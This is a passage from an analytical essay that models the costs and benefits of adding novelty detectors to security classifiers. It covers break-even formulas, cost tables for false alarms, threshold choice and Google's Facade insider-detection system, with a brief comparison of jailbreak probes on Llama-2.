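If N is a million, A is 100, q is 10% and f is 1% in the million-request service, the detector adds 10,000 false alarms a day, and there are ten new attacks to catch.

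| Cost of a false alarm | New attacks only the novelty detector catches | Cost per day | Extra catches per day | What a catch must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 6% | $50,000 | 0.6 | about $83,000 |
| $5 | 80% | $50,000 | 8 | $6,250 |
| $0.05 | 6% | $500 | 0.6 | about $830 |

These inputs are illustrative. Five dollars buys about five minutes of a junior analyst's time, the upper end of the one-to-five-minute range that *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) calls typical. A detection rate of 6% is between the averages of Zaro's two novelty detectors on unseen network attacks, and 80% is closer to the best novelty detector's rate on Heartbleed.

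Casoria and colleagues use $10.22 million as the average cost of a breach in the United States. Reviews at $50,000 a day cost about $18 million a year, so they pay for themselves only if the extra catches prevent nearly two average breaches a year. Reviews at $500 a day would need to prevent only one every 56 years.

The five-cent figure is too low because it leaves out the alarms that an automated reviewer passes to people. At AIDA's prices and error rates, the 10,000 false alarms would cost $1,090 to review, and about 117 of them would go to an analyst at $5 each. Allowing for the attacks AIDA dismisses, each extra attack caught must be worth about $2,900 for the detector to break even. The agent tested in *SIR-Bench* recognised 97.1% of attacks but rejected only 73.4% of false alarms. It would send about 2,660 false alarms a day to analysts, which raises the break-even value to about $23,000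 even if the agent were free. The break-even value depends most on how many false alarms the automated reviewer can close by itself.

### Fixed costs

If the detector also has a fixed cost of K per day, the rule becomes

V > (N f c + K) / (q A d)

Suppose two engineers take six months to build the detector, at $101 an hour. Spread over three years, as Casoria and colleagues do with one-off costs, their pay comes to about $190 a day. A quarter of an engineer's time for upkeep adds $140, and renting an H100 around the clock adds $190. The total is roughly $530 a day.

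Engineers become the main expense as reviews get cheaper. With $5 reviews, including the engineers' cost raises the first break-even value only from about $83,000 to $84,000 and the second from $6,250 to about $6,300. With five-cent reviews, it doubles the first value from about $830 to $1,700.

### Uncertain inputs

The next table starts from the first case, with a break-even value of about $83,000, and changes one input at a time.

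| Input | Range | What a catch must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that are new | 1% to 50% | $833,000 to $17,000 |
| Share of these that only the novelty detector catches | 1% to 80% | $500,000 to $6,250 |
| Attacks per day | 10 to 1,000 | $833,000 to $8,300 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $0.05 to $11 | $830 to $183,000 |
| Added false-positive rate | 0.1% to 2% | $8,300 to $167,000 |

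The operator can measure the added false-positive rate and the cost of a review by running the detector in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues measured their classifier's refusal rate this way. But shadow mode won't measure the extra catches. The first case has 0.6 extra catches among 10,000 false alarms, so an analyst who reviewed 1,000 alarms at random would have about a 6% chance of finding one. The operator has to estimate d from held-out attack families and red-team exercises.

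The share of new attacks, q, has to be estimated from incident records, which are usually short. Yang and colleagues had four years of alerts from the supercomputing centre, which had 11 successful attacks in that time. If one of those attacks had been new to a classifier, the 95% confidence interval for q would run from 0.2% to 41%, and the break-even value would be between about $20,000 and $3.6 million.

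V is also uncertain, and it is an average over all the extra catches, including attacks that would have failed anyway. At least 27% of the alerts that Yang and colleagues studied came from failed attempts, and only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. If one extra catch in 1,000 prevents $1 million of damage and the rest prevent nothing, V is $1,000.

The rule also assumes that the operator can buy more review time. Suppose instead that a novelty detector adds 10,000 alerts a day to the 4,330 that the team in TechSpective's report already receives, and the team still investigates about 1,600, chosen at random. The chance that anyone looks at a given alert falls from 37% to 11%. The team would then miss many attacks that its older detectors had flagged. Two in five respondents in the Expert Insights survey had disabled or considered disabling a detection rule because they couldn't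 keep up with its alerts.

### Choosing the threshold and comparing alternatives

A detector can pay for itself on average and still run at the wrong threshold. In the one-feature example, let the new attack be the one at −3, and let the novelty detector flag only low values, which the classifier ignores. With $5 reviews and ten new attacks a day, the costs are:

| Added false-positive rate | Extra catches per day | Average cost per catch | Cost of each further catch since the previous row |
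|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6 | about $1,100 | |
| 0.5% | 6.6 | about $3,800 | about $10,000 |
| 1% | 7.5 | about $6,700 | about $29,000 |

An operator who values a catch at $8,000 would pass the break-even test at 1%, but should stop at about 0.2%, where one more catch costs $8,000. Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris (2008), in *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification*, applied similar reasoning to classifiers by accounting for the costs of both kinds of error, and found a small improvement. They assumed that a false alarm costs much less than a missed attack. That is true of a single alarm, but 10,000 false alarms can cost more than the attack.

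The operator should also check whether loosening the classifier's threshold would catch more attacks for the same increase in false alarms. On Llama-2, raising the linear probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 5% caught about 8.6 more jailbreaks per 100 for each added percentage point. For the same increase in false alarms, a novelty detector that catches 6% of the new attacks adds only 0.6 catches per 100 jailbreaks, and one that catches 80% adds 8. Loosening the classifier is therefore the better first step on Llama-2, unless new attacks do much more damage than the others.

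Writing broader detection rules is another alternative, but like a novelty detector, it adds to analysts' workload. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that the increase is significant for rules that match a general characteristic of attacks, which rule writers expect to widen coverage.

### A detector with ten alarms a day

Facade shows how a novelty detector can meet the rule even in a very large company. It learns from about ten billion recorded accesses to documents, databases and internal websites. For the attack class, the program takes real accesses and assigns them to randomly chosen employees. The resulting score ranks an access by

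P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))

where a describes the resource through the people who have used it before, and c describes the employee through their colleagues. A low ratio means that people like this employee open this kind of resource less often than chance would predict. In the terms that Steinwart and colleagues use, the reference distribution is a company in which everyone opens files at random. A rarely used file doesn't raise an alarm merely for being rare.

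The highest-scoring simulated attack event ranked among the top three in a million. But Google would have to audit about one event in 10,000, or roughly 2,700 a day, to catch most types of simulated attack. To reduce that number, Facade drops an unusual event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a business reason. It then combines each employee's remaining events over seven days, counting each group of similar events once, and ranks employees instead of events.

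With ten audits a day, this found three or four of the 15 simulated attackers. If each audit costs $83, the same as a high-severity alert, that comes to about $300,000 a year. For a company with one such insider a year to break even, a catch would have to be worth $1.1 million to $1.5 million, assuming that real insiders are as easy to find as the simulated ones. A catch could plausibly be worth that much to a company guarding unreleased products, but probably not to most others. Kantchelian and colleagues also assume that analysts recognise every attacker they audit.

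Facade can't detect an employee who steals files from their own work, because those accesses look normal in context. Google relies on other defences against this kind of theft.

### What the rule advises

The table applies the rule to four common situations, assuming a million benign events and 100 attacks a day, with each review costing $5. In the first row, the operator has no labels and therefore no classifier, so every attack counts as new and q is 100%. In the other rows, 10% of attacks are new. If attackers imitate benign data so well that the detector flags attacks no more often than benign events, d equals f and the break-even value is $500,000 at any threshold.

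| Situation | Added false-positive rate and share of new attacks caught | What a catch must be worth | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels yet | 1% and 6% | about $8,300 | Start with a novelty detector if catches are worth that much, and keep every confirmed attack as a label. For text, first try a language model that judges from a written policy. |
| Stable, narrow benign behaviour | 0.01% and 80% | about $63, or $130 with fixed costs | Add a novelty detector. |
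| Varied benign traffic | 1% and 6% | about $83,000 | Improve or loosen the classifier first. Use novelty alarms only if grouping or automated review makes them cheap. |
| Attackers who imitate benign data | 1% and 1% | $500,000 | Don't add a novelty detector on the same features. Record something the attackers can't change, or judge many events together. |
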